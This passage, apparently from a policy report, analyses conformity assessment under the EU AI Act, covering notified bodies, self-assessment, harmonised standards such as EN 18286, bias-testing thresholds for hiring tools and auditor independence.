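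The same internal control procedure applies to every area in Annex III except biometrics. A provider can also hire an outside auditor, but the law gives the audit no special status. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other seven areas without new legislation, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

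### Recognising faces

AESIA gives the example of a biometric system that records attendance at work. Suppose a camera at a factory gate identifies employees by comparing their faces with a database. If the provider has applied harmonised standards that cover all the requirements, or common specifications (a substitute the Commission can write), it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.

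Most of the standards have not yet been published. Only the one on quality management was out by October 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Unless the others are published before the rules start to apply, providers of face recognition will need a notified body.

Under Annex VII, that body assesses the provider's quality management system and, separately, the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, so it could discover, for instance, that the factory system was trained on very few dark-skinned faces. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

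The notified body can obtain the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets and may not hinder many assessments much, since people cannot read a decision rule from the weights. But some methods, including formal verification, require the weights from the start, and an assessor who wanted to use such a method would first have to show that the other reasonable means had failed.

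If the system fails the assessment because of its training data, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body audits the provider periodically, has access to the premises where the system is developed, and can test the system again.

Providers can normally choose their notified body. However, a market surveillance authority assesses systems that the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use, and the European Data Protection Supervisor assesses systems for the EU's own institutions. These exceptions apply only to the Annex VII procedure, so once a full set of standards exists, a provider that follows them could assess its own face-recognition system for the police.

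The amendment adds another exception, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those that are part of a very large online platform. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body performs badly. The provider still pays but apparently no longer chooses the assessor. That would remove part of the conflict of interest that critics of notified bodies complain about, though only for a small group of providers.

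### Dosing insulin

AESIA's other example is a smart insulin pump. Suppose a neural network in the pump reads the patient's glucose level and sets the dose. The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and a pump that adjusts treatment automatically belongs in class III. A notified body must therefore assess the pump, which makes the network high-risk.

Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer must follow the procedure in the product law. For class III medical devices, a notified body either assesses the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation, or examines a specimen of the design and then checks that the finished products match it. In either case, it must also check that the AI Act's requirements are met. The manufacturer can add the Act's rules on quality management to the system it already runs for medical devices.

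The main advantage of this arrangement is that people who understand insulin pumps assess the whole pump. An AI specialist might treat an error of two units as a small deviation, while a device assessor would know that it could put a patient in hospital. The arrangement also avoids a second wait for assessment. AESIA reports that medical device assessments in Spain used to take about 6 to 12 months and that some were reaching 18.

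### The map of product laws

Product laws differ so much that it is hard to see what this arrangement requires in practice. Jacobs and colleagues therefore built a table with assessment procedures as rows and each law's product categories as columns. A cross marks each procedure a manufacturer can use, and numbers show which procedures go together, such as type examination and random checks for a lift's safety gear.

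Module H1 is the closest match to Annex VII among the standard EU modules, as it combines full quality assurance with an examination of the design. In the table, only the laws on lifts and cableways offer it. Many other products can go through procedures in which nobody audits the manufacturer's organisation.

The table also shows which products are not high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues worry most about custom-made medical devices. A manufacturer makes such a device for one patient on a written prescription, and the Medical Devices Regulation requires no third-party assessment unless the device is a class III implant. Their example is custom-made software that informs a diagnosis or treatment where a mistake could kill the patient. The Regulation puts this software in its highest risk class, but the AI Act does not classify it as high-risk. They call this a failure of legislative design that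 needs urgent correction.

The 2026 amendment did not close this gap. It kept the condition about third-party assessment but narrowed it slightly, excluding products that need a third party only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. In practice the gap may be small. The device law does not count mass-produced devices as custom-made merely because someone adapts them to a professional user's needs, so a company that trained one model and adjusted it for each hospital would probably not qualify for the exemption. Custom-made devices must also still meet the device law's safety requirements. But if AI makes it cheap to design a separate product for every patient, more manufacturers could use the exemption.

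Legislators sorted most of these products into risk classes before anyone thought of putting AI in them. A product that was safe enough for self-assessment with a mechanical control may not be safe enough with a neural network, but adding the network does not usually change its class. The draft guidelines confirm that the Act uses the existing classes without changing them.

Jacobs and colleagues also examine products, such as toys, that normally need third-party assessment but can avoid it if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act might not count AI in such a product as high-risk, since third-party assessment is not strictly required. They argue that it should count, because Article 43(3) has a special rule for high-risk products with this option, and the rule would otherwise have no purpose. The amendment supports their reading. It keeps the option for products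 that contain high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Until those exist, a manufacturer of a toy with an AI safety component needs a notified body.

### Assessing the system and the organisation

Jacobs and colleagues mainly argue that an assessor must examine both the AI system and the organisation behind it. An assessor cannot predict everything a neural network will do from a single examination, and the network's performance may decline later, for example because its own decisions influence the data it learns from. The assessor therefore needs to know how the company detects and corrects problems, and must return to check whether it does. Good procedures do not guarantee a good product, so the assessor must also examine the system itself.

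The original Article 43(3) of the AI Act added an examination of the AI system to the product law's procedure, but no assessment of quality management. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding that assessment but deleting the provisions on examining the AI system. Under this proposal, a notified body could have approved the organisation without testing the AI for products that a manufacturer can certify through quality assurance alone, such as some radio equipment.

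| Version of Article 43(3) | Must someone assess quality management? | Must someone examine the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Only if the product law requires it | Yes |
| Commission's proposal, 2025 | Yes | Only if the product law requires it |
| Adopted amendment, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The journal accepted their article in March 2026 and published it on 17 July, nine days after the date of the final regulation, so it covers only the proposal. The adopted text largely meets their objection. The European Parliament and Council added the assessment of quality management and kept the provisions on examining documentation, data and, if necessary, the model. They also added the part of Annex VII on periodic audits, which the original Article 43(3) lacked. For the insulin pump, a notified body must now assess both the network and the company's quality management, and audit the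 company periodically.

Parts of the objection still hold. The new text changes nothing for products that are not high-risk. It is also unclear how the text applies when a toy manufacturer uses standards to avoid third-party assessment. It requires an assessment of quality management but does not specify who carries it out in that case, and the provisions it borrows from Annex VII are written for assessments involving a notified body. Presumably the manufacturer would assess itself, and nobody would audit it afterwards.

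### Machinery and the power to remove duplicates

The amendment also takes machinery out of Article 43 by moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Section A lists the laws whose procedures Article 43(3) uses. Section B lists laws, including those on cars and aircraft, to which hardly any of the AI Act applies directly, because the Commission is supposed to write similar requirements into each sector's own rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

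A warehouse robot that uses a neural network to avoid people will therefore come under machinery law alone. That law already requires a third party to assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, although a network that stops learning before sale may fall outside this category. One option is type examination, which involves no regular audits of the organisation. Under its new power, the Commission can add safety requirements, including ones that reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, but it cannot change the assessment procedures. Unless the new requirements somehow provide for audits, the gap that Jacobs and colleagues identified will remain open for machines, even though it has closed for medical devices.

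For products still in Section A, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where the Act duplicates product law, and can then limit the duplicated requirements. It may do so only where the product law gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Medical device law, for example, already requires risk management, so a manufacturer might not need to meet a second set of risk management rules. The effect depends largely on what the Commission accepts as equivalent. A rule requiring a pump to be safe for patients in general is not obviously equivalent to one requiring the manufacturer to check whether the pump works less well for a particular group.

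### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators postponed them mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company could release a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it unassessed for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption probably helps AI companies less than makers of machines, because software that never changes soon becomes outdated, but it still gives companies a reason to delay improvements.

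### Self-assessment or outside review?

The strongest practical reason for relying on self-assessment is a shortage of assessors. According to AESIA, no notified body existed yet under the AI Act in December 2025. If every provider of hiring, credit and education software had needed one, many would have waited a long time, and small companies would have suffered most. The provider also knows its data and its system better than an outside assessor does. A careless self-assessment could be expensive, because the provider remains responsible for mistakes and risks fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE marking does not protect the provider from product liability claims.

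Outside review may also achieve less than its supporters hope while standards are missing. Without an agreed test for fairness in hiring, for example, each notified body would have to invent its own. These tests might differ, so the meaning of the certificate a provider paid for could depend on which body issued it.

Fines and lawsuits work only if somebody notices the harm. A failed lift brake is easy to notice, but an applicant whom a CV tool wrongly ranks 200th usually gets a rejection and never learns that the tool was at fault. Employers may not notice either, because they never see how the people they rejected would have performed. The Act therefore lets some companies assess their own systems even though their mistakes are especially hard for outsiders to detect.

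The Act's treatment of missing standards is also hard to defend. It bars providers of face recognition systems from assessing themselves when standards are missing, but lets providers of hiring systems do so with or without standards. Without standards, hiring providers have even more freedom to choose tests that their products will pass. Even if legislators considered face recognition more dangerous, that does not explain why standards should matter only for face recognition.

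The shortage of assessors is a good reason to introduce outside review gradually, but not to rule it out permanently. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend Annex VII in part, so it could start by requiring a notified body to examine the data and test results of hiring tools, without a full audit of each company. That would take less of the assessors' time and address the main weakness of internal control, that the provider both chooses the tests and judges the results. The Commission would first have to consider how well internal control works, and there will be little evidence of that until some time after December 2027. Market surveillance authorities could begin gathering this evidence by requesting the files of a random sample of providers and repeating their tests.

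## Can standards bodies write requirements that an assessor can check?

An authority that repeats a provider's tests needs to know which results count as a pass, but the AI Act gives no figures. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying a number or unit. The Act leaves standards writers to supply these details, as they did for lifts. For AI, they can readily write requirements for how a company organises its work, and the first finished European standard is of this kind. They have much more trouble specifying how well a system must perform, partly because test methods are immature and partly because some thresholds depend on political choices about fairness.

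### From "appropriate accuracy" to a test

To write a testable requirement, a committee has to decide what to measure, on which data, by what procedure, and what result is good enough. If a disease affects 1 patient in 100, software that declares everyone healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every sick patient. A useful clause would therefore set minimums for both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An assessor could check, for example, a clause that requires the software to find at least 95 per cent of 500 sick patients and clear at least 90 per cent of 500 healthy ones, all from hospitals that supplied no training data.

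The 95 per cent threshold would be too low for some diseases and needlessly high for others. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set such thresholds, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that a general standard define the test methods and that each sector set its own limits in a separate profile. A hospital and a railway could then use the same robustness test with different pass marks. This should work best in fields like medicine and rail, where regulators and engineers are used to setting such limits. It will be harder in hiring or education, where few people have set an error limit even for human decision makers.

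The test procedure is also a problem, because many AI systems give different outputs when run twice on the same input. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require stable measured properties rather than identical outputs. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and the seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. It would then vary the conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the score changed. Somebody would still have to decide how much variation is acceptable. For systems that generate text, a single score provides little information, so assessors would need groups of related tests, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which are difficult for two laboratories to carry out in the same way.

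### Bias in a hiring tool

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" against them. Suppose an assessor checks whether a tool that ranks CVs discriminates against women by running it on the files of 1,000 past applicants, 600 men and 400 women. The tool shortlists 120 of the men (20 per cent) and 60 of the women (15 per cent).

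A common measure of bias divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, which here gives 0.75. Under a rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool fails that test.

But suppose recruiters had judged 240 of the men and 120 of the women to be qualified, and the tool shortlisted only qualified people. It chose half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women. On a measure that compares only qualified applicants, the ratio is 1 and the tool passes. If the provider adjusted the tool to shortlist 20 per cent of the women too, the tool would have to choose two-thirds of the qualified women (80 of 120) but still only half of the qualified men.

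Which measure is better depends on whether the recruiters judged the applicants fairly. If they underrated women, the second measure hides the bias it should detect. A statistician cannot settle this from the data, because the data consist of the recruiters' judgements.

Even if the committee chooses the first measure and a limit of 0.8, it has to specify the size of the test. With 1,000 applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.57 to just under 1, so the tool fails if the provider has to show that the ratio is at least 0.8, but passes if the assessor has to show that it is below 0.8. If a tool shortlists 20 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.9, the provider would need to test it on about 2,400 applicants of each sex before the whole interval lay above 0.8. It is much harder to find that many applicants from a small ethnic minority.

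The finished clause might require at least 2,400 applicants from each group and a confidence interval entirely above 0.8. Two assessors with the same data would reach the same verdict, but that verdict might not match the law. EU discrimination law sets no fixed ratio, and it allows employers to use a requirement that puts women at a disadvantage if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. A fire service's strength requirement could fail the clause and still be lawful. A tool could also pass the clause overall while illegally marking down women whose CVs mention maternity leave.

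### Requirements for results and for procedures

A clause with a limit of 0.8 belongs in a performance standard, which specifies the result a product must achieve. A process standard specifies what the organisation must do. For the hiring tool, it might require the provider to choose a suitable measure of bias, record the reasons, set a limit before testing and document the outcome. An assessor can check all of this, but the committee would be leaving the value judgement to the provider, who could set the limit at 0.5, record a reason and still comply.

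Process requirements are still useful. A provider that has to set its limit in advance cannot choose one to fit its tool's results, and an assessor can challenge the written reason for the limit. The Act also requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, so buyers can compare products. But a buyer of hiring software may care more about speed and price than about rejected applicants.

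The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it will judge the AI standards against a checklist. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. These criteria favour performance standards, but the Act also requires providers to have a quality management system and a risk management process, and a standard for either has to be largely about procedures. The Commission has more reason to insist on measurable results for accuracy, robustness and bias.

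### The European standards since 2023

In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act took effect, the Commission asked them to write standards in ten areas by the end of April 2025, which gave them less than two years. A European standard takes six years on average, according to a Commission estimate in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), so the deadline would have been ambitious even for a subject with settled test methods.

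About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The European Commission reports that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It issued an amended request later that year. It also decided to have its own staff assess the finished AI standards, instead of the outside consultants it often relies on. Its officials attend the committee's meetings as non-voting observers, hoping to catch early the faults that used to lead to rejection at the end.

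In October 2025, with most of the work unfinished, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures. Normally, a draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then vote on the revised text. The boards allowed the AI standards to skip this vote if the enquiry went well. They also let a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. Skipping the vote saves months, but it means the national bodies can't reject a text that changed after the enquiry.

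The quality management standard, EN 18286, entered enquiry on 30 October 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, it was the first AI standard to reach this stage. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

EN 18286 applies to every sector and covers how a provider governs its AI work, controls each stage of a system's life and keeps documentation. Following it gives a presumption of conformity only with the legal requirements it covers, mainly those on quality management in Article 17, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that the standard "changes everything" is an exaggeration. A provider that follows the standard in full for a CV-ranking tool still has to find its own way to show that the tool is accurate and its data suitable.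 Providers of face recognition still need a notified body, because the standard alone does not cover all the requirements.

The other standards are at earlier stages. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May. Slovenia's standards body issued two more drafts in July, both from CEN-CENELEC: *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part covers logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

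| Subject | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft issued, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft issued, July 2026 |
| Accuracy, robustness, transparency, conformity assessment | Separate drafts | Not yet published as standards by October 2026 |

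EN 18286, the quality management standard, took almost a year to get from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around May 2027, about seven months before the rules for hiring tools and other Annex III systems apply. Any standard that enters its enquiry after early December 2026 would be too late. The standards on accuracy and robustness may well take longer than EN 18286 did, because they depend on measurements that experts have not yet agreed on.

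### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies that want a certificate sooner can seek one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A certifier examines whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits the standard's main clauses into 159 audit questions. The certificate shows that the management system met the requirements at the time of the audit. It covers only the activities within its stated scope, which may leave out some of the company's products.

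It does not certify that any particular AI system is safe. The provider of the CV-ranking tool could show the auditor its risk assessment, the minutes of the meeting that approved it and a plan for reviewing complaints, while the tool still marked down women. A good audit might reveal that nobody had tested for this, but the auditor would not normally run the test.

Surve and colleagues demonstrate a related problem with a fictional operator of driverless vehicles. They rated each of its practices on whether the company could trace it, carried it out, monitored it, improved it and coordinated it with other parts of the system. The company conformed on 89.9 per cent of the audit items, but only 34.3 per cent of those conforming items reached the method's high-assurance category. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22 to 46 per cent. Because the company is fictional,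 the figures don't measure how real certified companies perform, but they show how large the gap can be between meeting the standard's requirements and meeting them well.

Surve and colleagues also apply their method to an October 2023 accident involving a Cruise driverless taxi. Another car had thrown a pedestrian into the taxi's path. The taxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while she was trapped underneath. An audit of procedures might have asked whether Cruise had analysed what its cars should do after a collision, but finding the fault itself would have required testing the car in that situation.

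The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for giving a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants and none of them notices, the company may face little risk by ISO's definition, but the applicants have still lost the jobs. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess their systems' impact on individuals and society, so a certified company will already have some of the procedures that EN 18286 requires.

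### Who should choose the threshold?

Choosing 0.8 as the limit for bias in hiring affects every job applicant, so more people have reason to know who made that choice than who set the size of a screw thread. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the AI standards. It argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards because they are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and working documents and to name its experts' employers and its consultants' clients. It also considered the committee unbalanced. In a report that January, it had counted more than half of the members as employees of companies or consultancies.

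In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission said it had no official statistics on membership. It cited a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is hard to reconcile with the complainant's count, unless some of the independents are consultants whom the complainant counted as industry. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and its list of experts shows only which national body appointed each one.

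Headcounts are a poor guide to influence, since much depends on who has time to attend meetings and write text. Groups outside big industry have some power in JTC 21. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. But such groups have limited resources. The EU gives ANEC about 1.37 million euros a year and the European Trade Union Confederation 366,000 euros, for work on standards of every kind. In December 2026, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* repeated the call for small companies to have a stronger voice.

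The Commission defends industry's role by saying that the work requires people who understand how to build AI systems. Its own expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, but the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every AI provider. These are good reasons to let companies take part, but not to keep their names secret, since an expert can declare an employer and still contribute. The Commission replies that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and that somebody would first have to assess how disclosing names would affect their business model.

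The standards bodies replied, in an annex to the Commission's letter, that their rules keep working documents within the organisations that cooperate on a standard, but that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. They added that they had done more to inform the public about AI standards than about others, through a dedicated website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. A public enquiry gives outsiders a real chance to object, but it comes after the committee has made most of its choices, and the draft does not show who argued for which clause.

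Access to the finished text is a separate dispute. Standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling standards, and the catalogue lists a PDF of CEN-CENELEC's EN 18286 for sale. In 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission takes this to apply only after a standard has appeared in the Official Journal. On that reading, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since October 2026 but does not cover the drafts. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court did not decide whether the public also has a right to minutes and lists of participants.

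Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies to be more open, and suggested ways to do so. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this request two days later. Her suggestions bind neither the Commission nor the standards bodies.

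### Common specifications as a fallback

If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. The Commission, a public institution that answers to the European Parliament and the courts, would then choose the thresholds. *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) argues that this should happen only in exceptional cases, because common specifications can be less transparent and draw on a narrower range of independent experts. The transparency objection is weak while the standards bodies keep their own minutes closed. The objection about expertise is stronger, because Commission staff would face the same lack of metrics with fewer specialists to help them.

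In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications for AI and would reconsider only if the finished standards failed its review. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, which would help companies but give them no presumption of conformity. *Common Specifications*, a brief from the Swedish trade authority Kommerskollegium, also notes that nobody has resolved the copyright questions, which matter if the Commission wants its specifications to be freely available and compatible with international standards.

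In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which the Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt. EUbusiness reports that the regulation would set clearer deadlines, create free online repositories for harmonised standards and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also let companies rely on interim documents before the full standard is ready. This could suit AI well, because a committee could publish an agreed way to measure selection rates before anyone agrees on a limit. Authorities could then start collecting comparable results from hiring tools already in use.

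## What would have to change in the bodies that assess and accredit?

A shared method for measuring selection rates helps only if whoever applies it is competent, has enough access to the hiring tool, and has no financial reason to overlook a bad result. The EU has started to address competence by listing the kinds of AI that a notified body can apply to assess. It has done less about independence, since most providers that need an outside assessor still choose and pay one themselves. Capacity is the most urgent problem, because the rules for face recognition apply from December 2027 and the EU may not have designated any assessors by then.

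### Auditing procedures and judging models

A management-system auditor reads a company's procedures, interviews staff and samples records to check whether people follow the procedures. Suppose the maker of the factory-gate camera has ten photographs of each of 2,000 people, and its procedure is to keep 20 per cent of the photographs for testing. A test report shows 99 per cent accuracy on those 4,000 photographs. The auditor finds the procedure, the report and a manager's signature, and has no reason to object.

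A machine learning specialist would ask how the company chose the 4,000 test photographs. If it picked them at random, almost everyone in the test also appears in the training photographs, so the score is weak evidence of how well the camera would recognise a new employee. The quality records look normal, and only someone who knows this mistake would think to check for it.

The European association of accreditation bodies publishes a "preferred standard" for each assessment procedure, which national accreditors use to judge the assessors. For the notified-body procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act, it prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. Jacobs and colleagues report that it chose this standard because the notified body not only audits quality management but also assesses the system's technical documentation, which is product certification. The preference isn't binding,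 but accreditors will probably follow it, since neither the EU nor any member state had prescribed a standard when Jacobs and colleagues wrote.

The association often prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management-system certifiers, instead where a product law allows certification through full quality assurance, as for some boats and radio equipment. It adds that auditors must know the product well enough "to make professional judgments related to product requirements". Someone who knows radios could meet that condition without knowing how to test a neural network. Since the 2026 amendment, these assessors must examine the AI system as well as quality management, so the argument for ISO/IEC 17065 now seems to apply to them too.

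ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements on what an audit team must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. This should stop certifiers from sending auditors whose only experience is with office procedures. But they will still be auditing a management system, so a certifier can meet ISO/IEC 42006 in full without having shown that it can find the fault in the camera's test.

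ISO/IEC 17065 doesn't guarantee that skill either, because it applies to certifiers of every kind of product and leaves them to define the expertise each field needs. The accreditor has to judge whether they defined it well, so it needs its own AI specialists. It could also test applicants by giving them a system with known faults, such as the badly chosen photographs, and counting how many of the faults they find. Accreditors already do something similar with laboratories, which measure identical samples and compare results.

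### What a notified body may assess

A body that is competent to assess one kind of AI may know little about another. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council therefore added a list of codes to the Act, which applicants for designation must use to specify the systems they want to assess. Eleven AIP codes correspond to the product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Three AIB codes cover remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Eight AIH codes describe the technology, mostly by the type of data it processes. By combining codes, the authorities can require a body to know both the product and the kind of AI inside it.

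| System | Product or biometric code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0202, signal and audio data |
| Camera that identifies people at a distance | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Toy that makes up stories | AIP 0102, toys | AIH 0301, generative AI |

This is a clear improvement on a general designation for "AI", but the technology codes are broad. AIH 0201 covers systems that process structured data, which could mean a formula with five weights or a network with five million. These need very different tests. AIH 0401 covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It is hard to see how a body could prove its competence in technologies that nobody has listed yet. The Commission can add or change codes, and it will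 probably need to split AIH 0401.

The list also has no codes for hiring, credit or education, because providers in those areas assess themselves. If the Commission used its power to bring in notified bodies for hiring tools, it would first have to add a code, and the bodies would then have to apply for it. For outside review of hiring tools to begin by 2030, say, the code would need to exist well before then.

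### Laboratories, test data and access

Competent assessors also need something to test with. The best existing model is probably the face-recognition programme at NIST, the American standards agency. Developers send NIST their software in a form it can run but not easily read, and they don't have to hand over their training data or explain their weights. NIST then runs the software on photographs the developers have never seen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compared 189 algorithms using 18 million images of 8 million people, and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100.

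The method suits face recognition because every product does the same job with the same kind of input, and the laboratory knows who is in each photograph. Hiring tools vary in the inputs they take, and people disagree about which applicants a tool should have chosen. A laboratory could still submit the same few thousand CVs to every tool and compare selection rates. For medical devices, hospitals would have to supply scans with confirmed diagnoses, and keep supplying new ones as scanners change.

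Since 2023 the EU has co-funded shared test sites for AI in health care, manufacturing, farming and cities, with a total budget of more than 220 million euros over five years. These sites mainly help companies develop products. To produce evidence for certificates, they would need to be accredited as laboratories and to state how precise their results are. A laboratory that finds 95 per cent sensitivity on 500 sick patients has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so two laboratories that recruit different patients will often get slightly different results for the same software.

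Test data must also stay secret, which gets harder each time a laboratory uses them. Suppose a tool just below the required standard has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. A provider that submits 20 slightly different versions has up to a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95^20), even if it learns nothing from the failures. A laboratory therefore needs to limit retakes or replace some of the data each time.

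Notified bodies can see a provider's data, but they can obtain the model's weights only as a last resort. The Act gives public authorities, but not notified bodies, an express right to the system's automatic logs, so a notified body would have to request them as further evidence. It should request them routinely when it audits a system already in use, since they show how the system behaved with real users.

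Sensitive data pose a harder problem. Testers can't check whether a tool treats ethnic groups equally without knowing the ethnicity of the people in the test. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, lets providers use such data to find and correct bias, but they must keep other parties from accessing the data and delete them once the bias is corrected. A notified body that arrives six months later may find only a report of a test it can't repeat. Article 4a does not mention notified bodies or laboratories, so it is unclear how it affects their right to see test data. Legislators could solve this by letting a notified body or an accredited laboratory hold the data under the same safeguards. Until they do, a laboratory might have to recruit volunteers who consent.

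### When the assessed company pays

A notified body that refuses a certificate may lose years of audit fees from that client, and other clients may hear that it is strict. This pressure can affect decisions even when nobody takes a bribe. An assessor making judgements such as whether 300 foggy scenes are enough can lean towards yes each time and believe every decision was reasonable.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measures how much such incentives matter. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution every year, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. The researchers changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories for two years. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers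 to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a step known as back-checking. In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and were more honest under the new one, so a lack of skill or equipment can't explain the false reports. Factories under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

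Central payment would be easy to copy for AI. An authority could collect a fee from every provider and pay the notified bodies at a fixed rate. Random assignment is harder because it needs several bodies that can do the same job. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but Europe may have only one body qualified to assess a toy with generative AI, or none.

Back-checks have one advantage for AI, which is that a second laboratory can run an identical copy of a model on identical data and should get nearly the same score. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an auditor can blame a discrepancy on the weather or the production schedule. If an authority repeated a random fifth of all AI tests, an assessor who falsified ten results would have about an 11 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.8^10).

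But back-checks work only for measurements. A second assessor who disagrees about the 300 foggy scenes hasn't shown that the first was dishonest, or even wrong. The Gujarat auditors could have found the right answer with standard instruments, and many chose not to report it. Assessors of AI systems will often be unsure of the right answer, even when they are honest. Better incentives would make them more willing to refuse certificates but wouldn't help them decide which to refuse.

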